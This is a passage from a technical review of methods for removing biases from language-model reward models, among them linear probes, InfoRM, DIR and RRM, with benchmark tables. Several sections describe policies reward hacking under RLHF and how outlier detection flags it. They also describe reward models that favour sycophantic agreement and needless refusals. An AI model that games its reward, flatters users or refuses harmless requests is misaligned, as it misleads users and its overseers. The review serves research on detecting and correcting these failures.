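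The probe raised that to 47.1%. Hedging the correct answer had lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points across the five reward models. With the probe, the loss was under 2 points, and in two models hedging became a slight advantage. The preference for directness also came to depend on whether the reward model ranked the options correctly. When it did, it still scored the direct version higher more often than not, for every model and benchmark. When it did not, it usually scored the hedged version higher, in all but two of the 20 combinations, both on GSM8K. A single fixed direction cannot encode which questions the model gets right, so this information must be elsewhere in the activations, and the blanket penalty on hedging had masked it.

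The effect carries over to other text but is modest. On RewardBench 2, the hedging probe changed which response won in 257 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10, and the new winners averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones.

Stated confidence was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues ended each answer with "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" and recorded which ending earned the highest reward. They correlated that ending with whether the reward model had picked the right answer. A well-calibrated model would give "high" the highest reward on the questions it gets right. The table shows this correlation at each strength of correction.

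| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Removing the direction at full strength doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than 60% for the two Llama-based models, which had been the best calibrated. Fein and colleagues suggest that the preference for "high" in those models partly reflects real confidence, so removing the direction discards information. At half strength, the correlation rose for AllenAI's model and stayed the same for Skywork-Llama-8B. A developer would have to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

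### Answer position

Here the probe is a set of four directions, one for each position (A to D) the selected answer can occupy. On GSM8K, DeBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions of the correct option, and the correction cut this to 4.3. The standard deviation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI's model and barely changed for Skywork-Llama-8B (7.6 before, 7.7 after).

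Results were similarly mixed when the options appeared in an ordinary sentence. Skywork-Llama-8B was 24.3 points more accurate on GSM8K at one end of the list than at the other, and the correction reduced this difference to 19.1 points. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU, the difference grew from 3.3 to 5.5 points. Outside DeBERTa, the correction mostly reduced position bias only slightly, although Fein and colleagues count it among the biases that a probe can fix.

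### Agreement with the user

For sycophancy, the user's message ends with "I think the answer is" and a suggestion. The probe compares replies that repeat the suggestion with replies that give another answer. A useful correction would make a reward model less likely to follow a user who is wrong, without making it less likely to learn from a user who is right. On BigBench, the correction reduced both:

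| Reward model | Follows a wrong user, before → after | Helped by a right user, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

The first column covers questions the reward model answers correctly by itself, and the second those it gets wrong. On GSM8K, the correction made AllenAI's model worse in both columns, raising its agreement with wrong users from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowering its agreement with right ones from 96.3% to 27.6%. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, whenever the correction reduced agreement with wrong users, it also reduced agreement with right ones.

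This is largely because the probe is built from examples that separate agreement from disagreement, so it finds a direction for agreement in general, whether or not the user is right. Fein and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. AUCs for the five reward models ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, which suggests that their final layers hardly distinguish the two kinds.

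Research on generative language models suggests that this failure may not apply broadly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also uses difference-of-means directions, but computes them at every layer. In early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In middle layers the similarity drops below 0.2, so a probe there might separate the two kinds of agreement even if a probe at the final layer can't. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents the two kinds differently, yet the direction between average agreement and average disagreement overlaps equally with both. Steering the model along this direction cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also cut agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. This damage was much smaller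 than in the reward models.

Papadatos and Freedman's earlier success concerned a different kind of sycophancy. They asked a language model for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how far the claim shifted the feedback's tone. As the number of responses to choose from increased, up to 32, the shift grew when the original reward model chose the best one and shrank when their probe's penalty was included. But feedback on a poem has no correct answer, so this test can't show whether the penalty also suppressed deserved praise.

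### Sensitivity to a model's style

Fein and colleagues measured the bias toward particular models' writing differently. For each of 4,800 responses, they computed how probable the text was, per byte, under a given language model, then subtracted the median for nine other models. A high value means the text is unusually typical of that model. They then correlated these values with the rewards.

Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned higher rewards from all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Text typical of Llama-2-7B earned lower rewards from all three Skywork models, with correlations down to −0.21. Part of this pattern may reflect correct judgment, since Llama 2 is the older model and text that resembles its output may be worse. Subtracting the median controls for how predictable a response is in general, but not for its quality.

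They argue that "a simple global debiasing" such as a linear probe cannot work here, because style is entangled with content and comes from several sources that vary with the prompt. They don't support this with rewards measured before and after removing a style direction, whereas the failure on sycophancy was measured.

### What the correction costs

Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% without correction to 69.3% with the combined correction for length, hedging, position and stated confidence. Fein and colleagues ran a non-inferiority test on this loss, which checks whether a loss greater than a chosen margin can be ruled out. They set the margin at five points, roughly the spread among the top five reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

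That margin is generous, since a correction could drop the best reward model to fifth place and still pass. The measured losses are more reassuring than the test, with the largest being 1.9 points for AllenAI's model and 1.7 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The average loss was 0.8 points, or about 1 point without DeBERTa, which had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. It scored 26.4% before correction, and guessing would score about 25%.

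Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the size of the rewards. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. Fein and colleagues see such narrowing as a sign that spurious rewards have gone, and they may be partly right. But if rewards shrink to about a quarter and β stays the same, the effect is roughly that of quadrupling β, and the policy will move much less from its starting point. A developer who adds the correction halfway through a project would need to retune β.

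### Choosing among 64 responses

Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction with best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks one of 64 responses from a small Llama model. They compared the correction with Huang's LOWESS calibration, which subtracts the average score of responses of similar length. For AlpacaEval, they built new probes from the longest and shortest responses to 293 prompts and tested them on 512 other prompts.

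When Fein and colleagues pooled the responses to all prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, as its designers intended. However, best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation averaged 0.10 before correction, 0.12 with calibration and 0.04 with the probe. Calibration made all four newer models favor short responses, three of them more strongly than they had originally favored long or short ones.

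The probe's picks also did better on average, with a length-controlled win rate of 51.1% against the uncorrected model's picks, compared with 49.7% for calibration. The probe beat calibration on four reward models and lost on AllenAI's, where its win rate of 46.2% was significantly worse than no correction. Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested both methods and also count the probe as an improvement on four of the five models.

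On GSM8K, where correctness is easier to check, the probe raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%, while calibration lowered it to 61.2%. Almost all of the probe's gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. Their scores had correlations with length no stronger than 0.03 among these 64 natural attempts. The penalty on long answers that was clear with rewritten solutions seems to matter little when the candidates are all of ordinary length.

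Since the AlpacaEval probes came from AlpacaEval prompts, these results show that a probe works on new prompts of the same kind, not that the mathematics probe would have worked on AlpacaEval. Fein and colleagues say the choice of examples matters in open-ended tasks.

### One procedure, but a new probe for each bias

This method requires each bias to be named and given its own set of matched examples. Related methods that edit a reward model's activations also require someone to name the bias first. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply a sparse autoencoder to the early layers. This is a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once. They take 500 responses with and without Markdown, find the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and switch them off. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose by an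 average of 7.3 points across six reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a method that finds individual neurons correlated with five familiar spurious attributes and replaces their activations with median values. *BiasReducer* chooses which edits to apply to each dataset, but only from a list of attributes that its designers defined beforehand.

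Fein and colleagues sort biases by whether this kind of correction works. Length, hedging and position are "low-complexity" biases, which a linear direction captures well enough to remove. Sycophancy and model style are "high-complexity" biases, which are entangled with context and useful signals. This definition is nearly circular, so they add a separate test. They train a classifier to detect the attribute in the activations, remove the direction it used, and train a second classifier. For hedging, the AUC fell from between 0.81 and 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.56, which is near chance, so one direction held nearly all the information the classifiers could detect. For length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the second classifier still reached 0.77, so even a "low-complexity" bias can occupy several directions in a small model.

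The two groups also look less distinct on the same test. For style, AUC fell from between 0.66 and 0.85 to about 0.53 in four of the five models. The drop for style in AllenAI's model (0.66 to 0.54) was nearly the same as the drop for position in Skywork-Llama-8B (0.64 to 0.52), even though position is classed as a simple bias. On this evidence, style might be easier to remove than Fein and colleagues expect, although being able to erase an attribute from the activations doesn't guarantee that the reward will improve.

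Sycophancy is the stronger case against a single fix. At any value of α, the correction changes the reward by the same amount per unit of agreement, whether the user is right or wrong. If one user says the capital of Australia is Canberra and another says it is Sydney, a reward model should favor agreeing with the first and disagreeing with the second. A correction that depends only on agreement will be wrong for one of them.

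## Information penalties with and without a named bias

A linear probe removes one direction from a reward model's activations and leaves any part of the bias that lies elsewhere. Mutual information measures both linear and nonlinear statistical dependence, and two methods use it as a penalty while training the reward model. InfoRM penalizes all information about a response that doesn't help predict which response people prefer, so developers don't have to name a bias. DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models) penalizes information about one attribute, which developers must label in every training pair.

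### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

The mutual information between two quantities A and B is

I(A; B) = average of log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

It is zero if A and B are independent, and it grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. Take the RLCD pairs, where the longer response was better 63.1% of the time, and shuffle the order within each pair. Let A be whether the first response is longer and B whether it is better. Then

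I(A; B) = 0.631 log(0.631/0.5) + 0.369 log(0.369/0.5) ≈ 0.035.

Mutual information is measured in nats here, and two yes/no quantities can share at most log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The 0.035 nats equals the earlier drop in average loss, from 0.693 to 0.658, when the reward model learned a bonus for length. Lowering the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent here to gaining information about the label.

The information bottleneck is a training objective built from two such terms. For an input X, an internal representation S and a label Y to predict, training maximizes

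I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S).

The first term rewards a representation that predicts the label. The second term penalizes, with weight λ, all the information the representation retains about the input. Keeping a detail therefore improves the objective only if it helps prediction enough to outweigh the added penalty.

### InfoRM: compressing everything

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the bottleneck to reward models. X is the text of a prompt and response, and Y is the preference label. The paper replaces the second term with I(X; S | Y), which measures only the information S carries about the text once the label is known.

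An ordinary reward model turns its last activations directly into a score. InfoRM first squeezes them through a much smaller layer, in three steps:

1. A linear layer turns the activations into a mean μ and a spread σ for each of up to 128 numbers.
2. Training adds random noise, so that each number becomes μ + σε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution.
3. A small network turns these noisy numbers into the reward.

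The loss for a preference pair is

Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (KL for chosen + KL for rejected).

Each KL term measures how far the distribution of a response's numbers lies from a fixed normal distribution centered on zero. If that distribution has unit variance, a single number costs

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

A number that is pure noise (μ = 0, σ = 1) adds no penalty and carries no information about the text. To pass on a feature of the text, the reward model has to move μ away from zero or shrink the noise, and both increase the penalty. The formula has no term for length, flattery or any other attribute.

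### What compression achieved

The first experiments simulated the human annotator with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labeled pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Miao's team trained policies with PPO and tracked the gold score. With a standard reward model, the learned reward kept rising while the gold score fell, which is reward hacking. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. InfoRM also held up better on prompts from a different dataset.

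These results show resistance to noise more clearly than resistance to bias. Random label flips are unrelated to any attribute of the responses, whereas a length bias pushes the labels in a consistent direction. The gold model may also have its own biases, and the evaluation would count a policy that satisfies them as a success.

The second set of experiments used Anthropic's human preference data for helpful and harmless answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on a standard reward model and lost 12.0%. Against a policy trained on a standard reward model with a tuned KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. Its lead was smallest over WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. On the AlpacaFarm prompts, InfoRM won 30.3% of comparisons with WARM and lost 29.2%.

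The evidence on unnamed biases comes from examining the policies' answers after training. Across a dozen datasets, InfoRM's policies wrote clearly shorter answers than the standard reward model's, although nothing in training referred to length. A GPT-4 judge that favors long answers would therefore have understated InfoRM's win rates. The shorter answers don't by themselves show that the reward model has stopped favoring length, because runaway repetition is a common symptom of reward hacking, and any method that delays the hacking will shorten the answers. Miao and colleagues also report fewer needless refusals of harmless requests, but they support this with individual examples.

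RM-Bench, which was built around style, is a more direct test. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained InfoRM on four language models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a follow-up by much the same team. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 1.2 points over a standard reward model on RM-Bench, compared with 1.2 to 3.8 points on the original RewardBench. The follow-up calls these results a substantial improvement in generalization, which seems generous for RM-Bench.

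### Reward hacking as an outlier

As a side effect, compression made reward hacking easier to detect. The researchers compared responses from before and after policy training. In InfoRM's small internal space, most responses that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking lay far from the rest. GPT-4 looked for excessive caution, answers that missed the user's intent, and long or repetitive text. In a standard reward model's activations, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

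The 2024 paper turned this into a warning signal, the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the policy's responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest SFT response, multiplies each distance by the cluster's size and adds up the results. On helpfulness prompts, the index for a policy trained on the standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700. A developer could stop training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change. The index lags behind the hacking, though, and computing it requires generating responses to a test set.

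The follow-up replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √[(s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)],

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the SFT responses. This distance counts in units of normal variation. If SFT responses have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on the first axis and 5 on the second. The new warning signal is the share of responses so distant that fewer than 1% of SFT responses should lie as far out.

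Training can also penalize the distance by having the policy maximize r − γ · D, which the follow-up calls IBL regularization. A KL penalty keeps each token's probability close to the SFT model's, but IBL allows any wording as long as the response isn't in an unusual part of InfoRM's latent space.

The team added this penalty partly because compression alone had not stopped the hacking. On the harmlessness prompts, the InfoRM policy's win rate still declined late in training. The table shows wins and losses on those prompts against a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

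| Language model | InfoRM: wins / losses | InfoRM with IBL: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |

Without IBL, InfoRM lost more often than it won on two of the four models. A likely reason is that refusing is often the right answer in harmlessness data. Refusal then predicts the label well, so the bottleneck would tend to keep information about it, even on requests where refusing is unhelpful.

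IBL doesn't require a named bias either, but it penalizes responses for differing from the SFT model's, whether or not they are biased. It may therefore miss a policy that pads every answer slightly, and it could penalize an answer much better than anything the SFT model wrote.

### DIR: an auxiliary network that looks for the bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, keep the bottleneck's structure but change what they penalize. If b is the label for a bias, they maximize

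I(preference prediction; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference prediction; b).

Minimizing the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss handles the first term because it raises a lower bound on that information. For the second term, Li's team uses the fact that the prediction depends on the responses only through the reward model's last activations, H. The prediction therefore cannot contain more information about b than H does, so removing information about b from H also removes it from the prediction.

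They estimate the information in H with an auxiliary network, a two-layer classifier q that tries to predict b. Its input is the difference between the activations for the chosen and the rejected response. For length, b is simply whether the chosen response is the longer one. The estimate is called the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, or CLUB:

I(H; b) ≤ average log q(b | H) for matched pairs − average log q(b | H) for shuffled pairs.

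Suppose a batch contains two preference pairs, the chosen response is longer in one and shorter in the other, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in both. The first average, over the correct labels, is log 0.9 ≈ −0.105. The second average covers every combination of activations and labels in the batch, so it is (log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2 ≈ −1.204. The penalty is the difference, about 1.10. If the classifier can only give each label a probability of 0.5, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

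Training alternates between the two networks. In each batch, the classifier first takes some steps to get better at predicting b. The reward model then takes a step to reduce

Bradley-Terry loss + λ · CLUB,

which makes its activations less useful to the classifier. (The loss as printed in the paper has the opposite sign on the second term, which would reward dependence on b, but the text makes the intention clear.) Training a reward model took 67 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 50 for the standard version.

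If the classifier q is too weak to detect the attribute, the bound is loose and the penalty will be small even though the information is still there.

If the activations held no information about whether the chosen response is longer, the reward difference would have the same distribution whether the chosen response was longer or shorter. The reward model would then be exactly as accurate when the longer response is better as when the shorter one is, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss. Bu and colleagues' results suggest that enforcing such a strict standard can discard legitimate reasons to prefer a longer answer.

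### Length and format

To test DIR on length bias, Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.533 with the standard loss and 0.468 with DIR. DIR had the lowest correlation of the methods they compared, but most of the correlation remained.

A higher λ removes more bias but can lower accuracy elsewhere. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. It also reduced accuracy on the easy comparisons from 88.9% to 74.9% and significantly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, so Li's group used λ = 1 in the main experiments. At that setting, DIR did no better on the hard comparisons than ALBM, the adaptive length correction by Bu and colleagues.

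They then trained two policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Average scores were as follows:

| Reward used in PPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 62.83 | 55.68 |
| Skywork's public reward model | 63.31 | 56.94 |
| Length penalty | 61.36 | 56.54 |
| ALBM | 63.92 | 57.72 |
| InfoRM | 62.80 | 55.34 |
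| DIR | 66.20 | 59.25 |

DIR has the best average for both policies, but 2.6 of the 3.4 points it added to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average came from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The model's score there rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, and most of the other reward models produced a similar jump, so the policy probably learned to answer in a form the benchmark accepts.

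On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, the DIR policy based on Llama-3.1 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for ALBM and 754 for the baseline. It won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline, though the judge's instructions asked for concise answers, which helps any method that shortens them. On AlpacaEval, the DIR policy's length-controlled win rate against a GPT-4 model was 19.7%, compared with 13.2% for Skywork's reward model and 11.0% for InfoRM. Its raw win rate was 31.3%, so length still accounted for a good part of its wins.

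Li's team also added the penalty directly to the DPO loss. For Llama-3.1, the win rate against the base model was 44.1% with plain DPO, 46.6% with a version of DPO designed to control length, and 49.1% with the penalty. All three rates are below 50%, so the penalty mostly reduced the harm from this round of training.

In the format experiment, the researchers planted the bias by adding a small number of false preference pairs to 71,600 ordinary ones. In the false pairs, the "better" response was the same text in bold (0.7% of pairs) or as a list (1.4%). These were enough to make a standard reward model prefer bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. An existing method for format bias reduced the bias about as much, but DIR scored higher on three of RewardBench's four categories.

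Deleting the biased examples also worked, with preferences of 49.0% and 52.5%. But it lowered scores in every RewardBench category by 4 to 8 points, which Li and colleagues take as a reason to prefer DIR. If only the planted examples were deleted, the drop is surprisingly large, since they made up about 2% of the data and were all mislabeled. Variation between training runs may explain some of it.

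### The sycophancy comparison

The sycophancy experiment is the most informative comparison of the two approaches because it tests a standard reward model, InfoRM and DIR in the same way. Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of one response in 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs from HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. Within those pairs, they added the phrase to the chosen response 30%, 50% or 70% of the time and to the rejected response otherwise. The phrase therefore predicts the chosen response at 70%, the rejected response at 30%, and neither at 50%.

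Each cell gives accuracy first on natural test pairs and then on adversarial ones, in which the rejected response always begins with the phrase.

| Pairs with the phrase | Phrase on the chosen response | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 85.5 / 91.0 | 88.9 / 91.2 | 89.8 / 93.6 |
| 20% | 50% | 85.7 / 84.9 | 90.3 / 87.9 | 88.2 / 90.9 |
| 20% | 70% | 85.2 / 83.1 | 86.0 / 86.6 | 87.5 / 85.1 |
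| 40% | 30% | 86.0 / 88.9 | 88.1 / 90.3 | 87.4 / 93.9 |
| 40% | 50% | 87.0 / 84.8 | 87.7 / 88.3 | 89.8 / 89.1 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4 / 82.6 | 86.3 / 87.2 | 87.4 / 88.6 |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3 / 90.7 | 89.5 / 91.9 | 88.0 / 92.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3 / 85.3 | 86.3 / 87.5 | 86.2 / 90.3 |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4 / 79.7 | 86.4 / 84.0 | 87.2 / 86.2 |

DIR has the highest adversarial accuracy in eight of the nine settings, and Li and colleagues conclude that explicit debiasing is the more robust approach. But adversarial accuracy depends on both the reward model's general quality and how much the phrase affects it. Both methods also improved average accuracy on natural pairs, from 85.4% to 87.7% with InfoRM and 87.9% with DIR, and that part of the gain does not come from resisting the phrase at test time.

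The gap between the two accuracies distinguishes the reward models better. A reward model that ignored the phrase should be equally accurate on both versions of the test. The average absolute gap is 3.5 points for the standard reward model, 1.7 for InfoRM and 3.0 for DIR. InfoRM has a smaller gap than DIR in every setting except the last, although only DIR had labels for the phrase.

Much of DIR's gap between natural and adversarial accuracy comes from settings where its adversarial accuracy is higher. At 40% contamination with the phrase mostly on rejected responses, DIR scored 87.4% on natural pairs and 93.9% on adversarial ones. It seems to have learned to penalize the phrase, which helps in a test that puts the phrase only on bad responses but would hurt if a good answer began with it. The table has one result per setting and no measure of spread, so differences of a point or two may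 be chance, and the results don't establish that InfoRM is better. They do weaken the claim that naming the bias made the reward model less sensitive to it.

The test is also narrow. It uses a fixed four-word opening, which is easy for a classifier to detect and appears regardless of what the user said. The form of sycophancy on which Fein and colleagues' probe failed is different because it involves agreeing with a user's false claim. The experiment also didn't train a policy on the reward model, so it didn't test whether a policy would exploit any remaining bias.

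### Can compression remove a bias that predicts the label?

Li and colleagues object that methods like InfoRM "cannot guarantee the mitigation of inductive biases", because the objective doesn't refer to the biased attribute. The RLCD figures can be used to check this argument. If InfoRM stored one extra fact about a pair, namely which response is longer, it would gain 0.035 nats of information about the label. It would also store 0.658 nats unrelated to the label, and the bottleneck penalizes only those.

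At λ = 0.1, the setting that worked best in Miao and colleagues' tests, the penalty for storing the fact is 0.066, which is more than the fact is worth, so training should drop it. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.007 and training should keep it. If the longer response were better in 80% of pairs, the fact would be worth 0.193 nats and the penalty would be only 0.050 even at λ = 0.1, so the setting that removes a weak length bias would leave a strong one in place.

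The objection is therefore correct, and the problem goes further than a missing guarantee. A real sign of quality that picks the better response 63.1% of the time predicts quality as well as length does and incurs the same information penalty, so compression removes weak clues whether or not they are spurious.

InfoRM can still do better than this calculation suggests, because a real reward model can use many features besides length. If the labels are correct and the representation already captures what makes an answer good, length adds too little to the prediction to justify the information penalty for encoding it. But if annotators themselves favor long or flattering answers, those attributes predict their choices even after accounting for quality, and a bottleneck trained on those choices will tend to keep them.

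The experiments fit this account reasonably well. The phrase predicted the label most strongly when it appeared in 80% of pairs, mostly on the chosen response. In that setting, the standard reward model lost 6.7 points on adversarial pairs, InfoRM lost 2.4 and DIR lost 1.0. InfoRM removed most of the loss without a label for the bias, but DIR removed more. When the phrase was rarer, there was almost no loss for InfoRM to remove.

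### Two biases in one training run

DIR can also correct several biases at once, with a separate label, classifier and penalty for each. Li and colleagues tried this with length and the planted phrase, placing the phrase in the chosen response 70% of the time.

| Reward model | Correlation with length, 40% / 80% contaminated | Adversarial accuracy, 40% / 80% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.481 / 0.467 | 82.6% / 79.7% |
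| DIR, length only | 0.424 / 0.408 | not reported |
| DIR, phrase only | not reported | 88.6% / 86.2% |
| DIR, both | 0.445 / 0.424 | 84.4% / 85.1% |

The combined version reduced both biases, but each by less than the version devoted to it. At 40% contamination, it kept less than a third of the improvement in adversarial accuracy, and its score of 84.4% was below InfoRM's 87.2%. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was still highest with both penalties, at 70.0% and 68.9%, against 67.3% and 65.8% for the standard reward model. Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off. They didn't train a policy on the combined reward model, so the experiment can't show whether a policy would have exploited a third bias.

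DIR still requires developers to name each new bias and label it in tens of thousands of pairs. The researchers could label the phrase because they had planted it. For flattery or unfounded confidence in ordinary data, a developer would need annotators or another model to supply the labels, and labeling mistakes would affect DIR's correction.

The label also limits which biases DIR can detect within a named attribute. Li and colleagues present mutual information as a way to detect nonlinear biases that correlation misses, but for length they reduce b to "longer" or "shorter". The earlier reward model that favors answers close to 150 tokens would prefer the longer answer when the rival has 100 tokens and the shorter one when the rival has 200, so across many pairs the label may be unrelated to the bias. The penalty would then be close to zero, and the preference for 150 tokens would remain.

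## Training on altered response pairs

InfoRM and DIR change the reward model's training loss. Developers can also keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change the preference pairs. Counterfactual data augmentation adds pairs that differ from the originals in one respect, such as the prompt or the length of a response, and gives each the label it should have. RRM and Crome do this without a list of biases, while two other methods target biases that their designers chose in advance.

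### RRM: responses to other prompts

In an ordinary preference dataset, both responses answer the prompt, so a reward model can get many pairs right without using the prompt, by learning to spot the longer response or the one with more bold text. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) describes this problem with a causal diagram. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal, S, which is how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact, A, such as length, formatting or stock phrases. The preference label should depend on S but not on A.

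Ordinary preference data can't always show whether a feature such as length affects which response is preferred. If the better response is always the longer one, a reward model that scores quality and one that scores length fit the labels equally well. Liu et al. distinguish the two by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts.

They shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each prompt two partner examples and therefore four responses written for other prompts. Combining these with the prompt's own two responses produces 14 new pairs:

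- In eight pairs, only one response was written for the prompt. That response wins, even if annotators rejected it in the original pair.
- In six pairs, neither response was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie.

Take a dataset with a one-line answer about boiling eggs, a 300-word answer about bond yields and a one-line answer about Peru.

| Prompt | First response | Second response | Label |
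|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | One line on eggs | 300 words on bonds | First wins |
| How do bond yields work? | One line on eggs | 300 words on bonds | Second wins |
| How long should I boil an egg? | One line on Peru | 300 words on bonds | Tie |

Suppose a reward model gives the longer response a bonus of 0.54, as in the RLCD example, and has learned nothing about relevance. Under the egg prompt, it gives the egg answer only a 37% chance of beating the bond answer. Training corrects this by lowering the length bonus and raising the reward for relevance. Under the bond prompt, training raises the length bonus again, but by less, because the model already gives the bond answer a 63% chance of winning.

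This pressure on length fades as the model learns relevance. With a bonus of 3 points for relevance, the egg answer has a 92% probability of winning under its own prompt and the bond answer 97% under its own, which leaves little to correct. Relevance does not distinguish the two responses in a tie, so the ties keep pushing the length bonus toward zero. Once this two-number model has fully learned relevance, the length bonus is about 0.07 with six ties per original pair, whereas without ties it would return to 0.54.

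### What RRM achieved

Liu's team started with 700,000 preference pairs and the language model Gemma-2-9b-it. Their reward model reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each one separately. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the altered pairs and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. These and the original pairs made up 2.4 million training examples.

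In about 60% of the original pairs, the chosen response was the longer one. In the enlarged dataset, chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones. The filter probably contributed to this, since it keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong, and in many of those the longer response is the rejected one.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, the category of difficult conversation pairs, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Safety improved by 5 points, while reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding, which would explain why reasoning didn't improve, but not why it fell. The labels may be partly responsible, because they are based on the assumption that a rejected response is still acceptable. A rejected solution to a mathematics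 problem is often wrong, yet the new pairs label it as the better response because it is on topic.

The effect on policies was larger. The table shows results against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
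| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM raised even the raw win rate while making answers much shorter, so the judge's length bias can't explain the improvement. It also beat ODIN, which was designed specifically to correct length bias, on AlpacaEval. ODIN scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations (8.39 against 8.31).

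Dropping the ties made almost no difference, contrary to what the two-number model would suggest. A real reward model doesn't learn relevance perfectly in a single pass through the data, and in most of the pairs left after filtering, relevance conflicts with some artifact. The pairs with one relevant response can therefore keep changing the weight the reward model gives to length throughout training.

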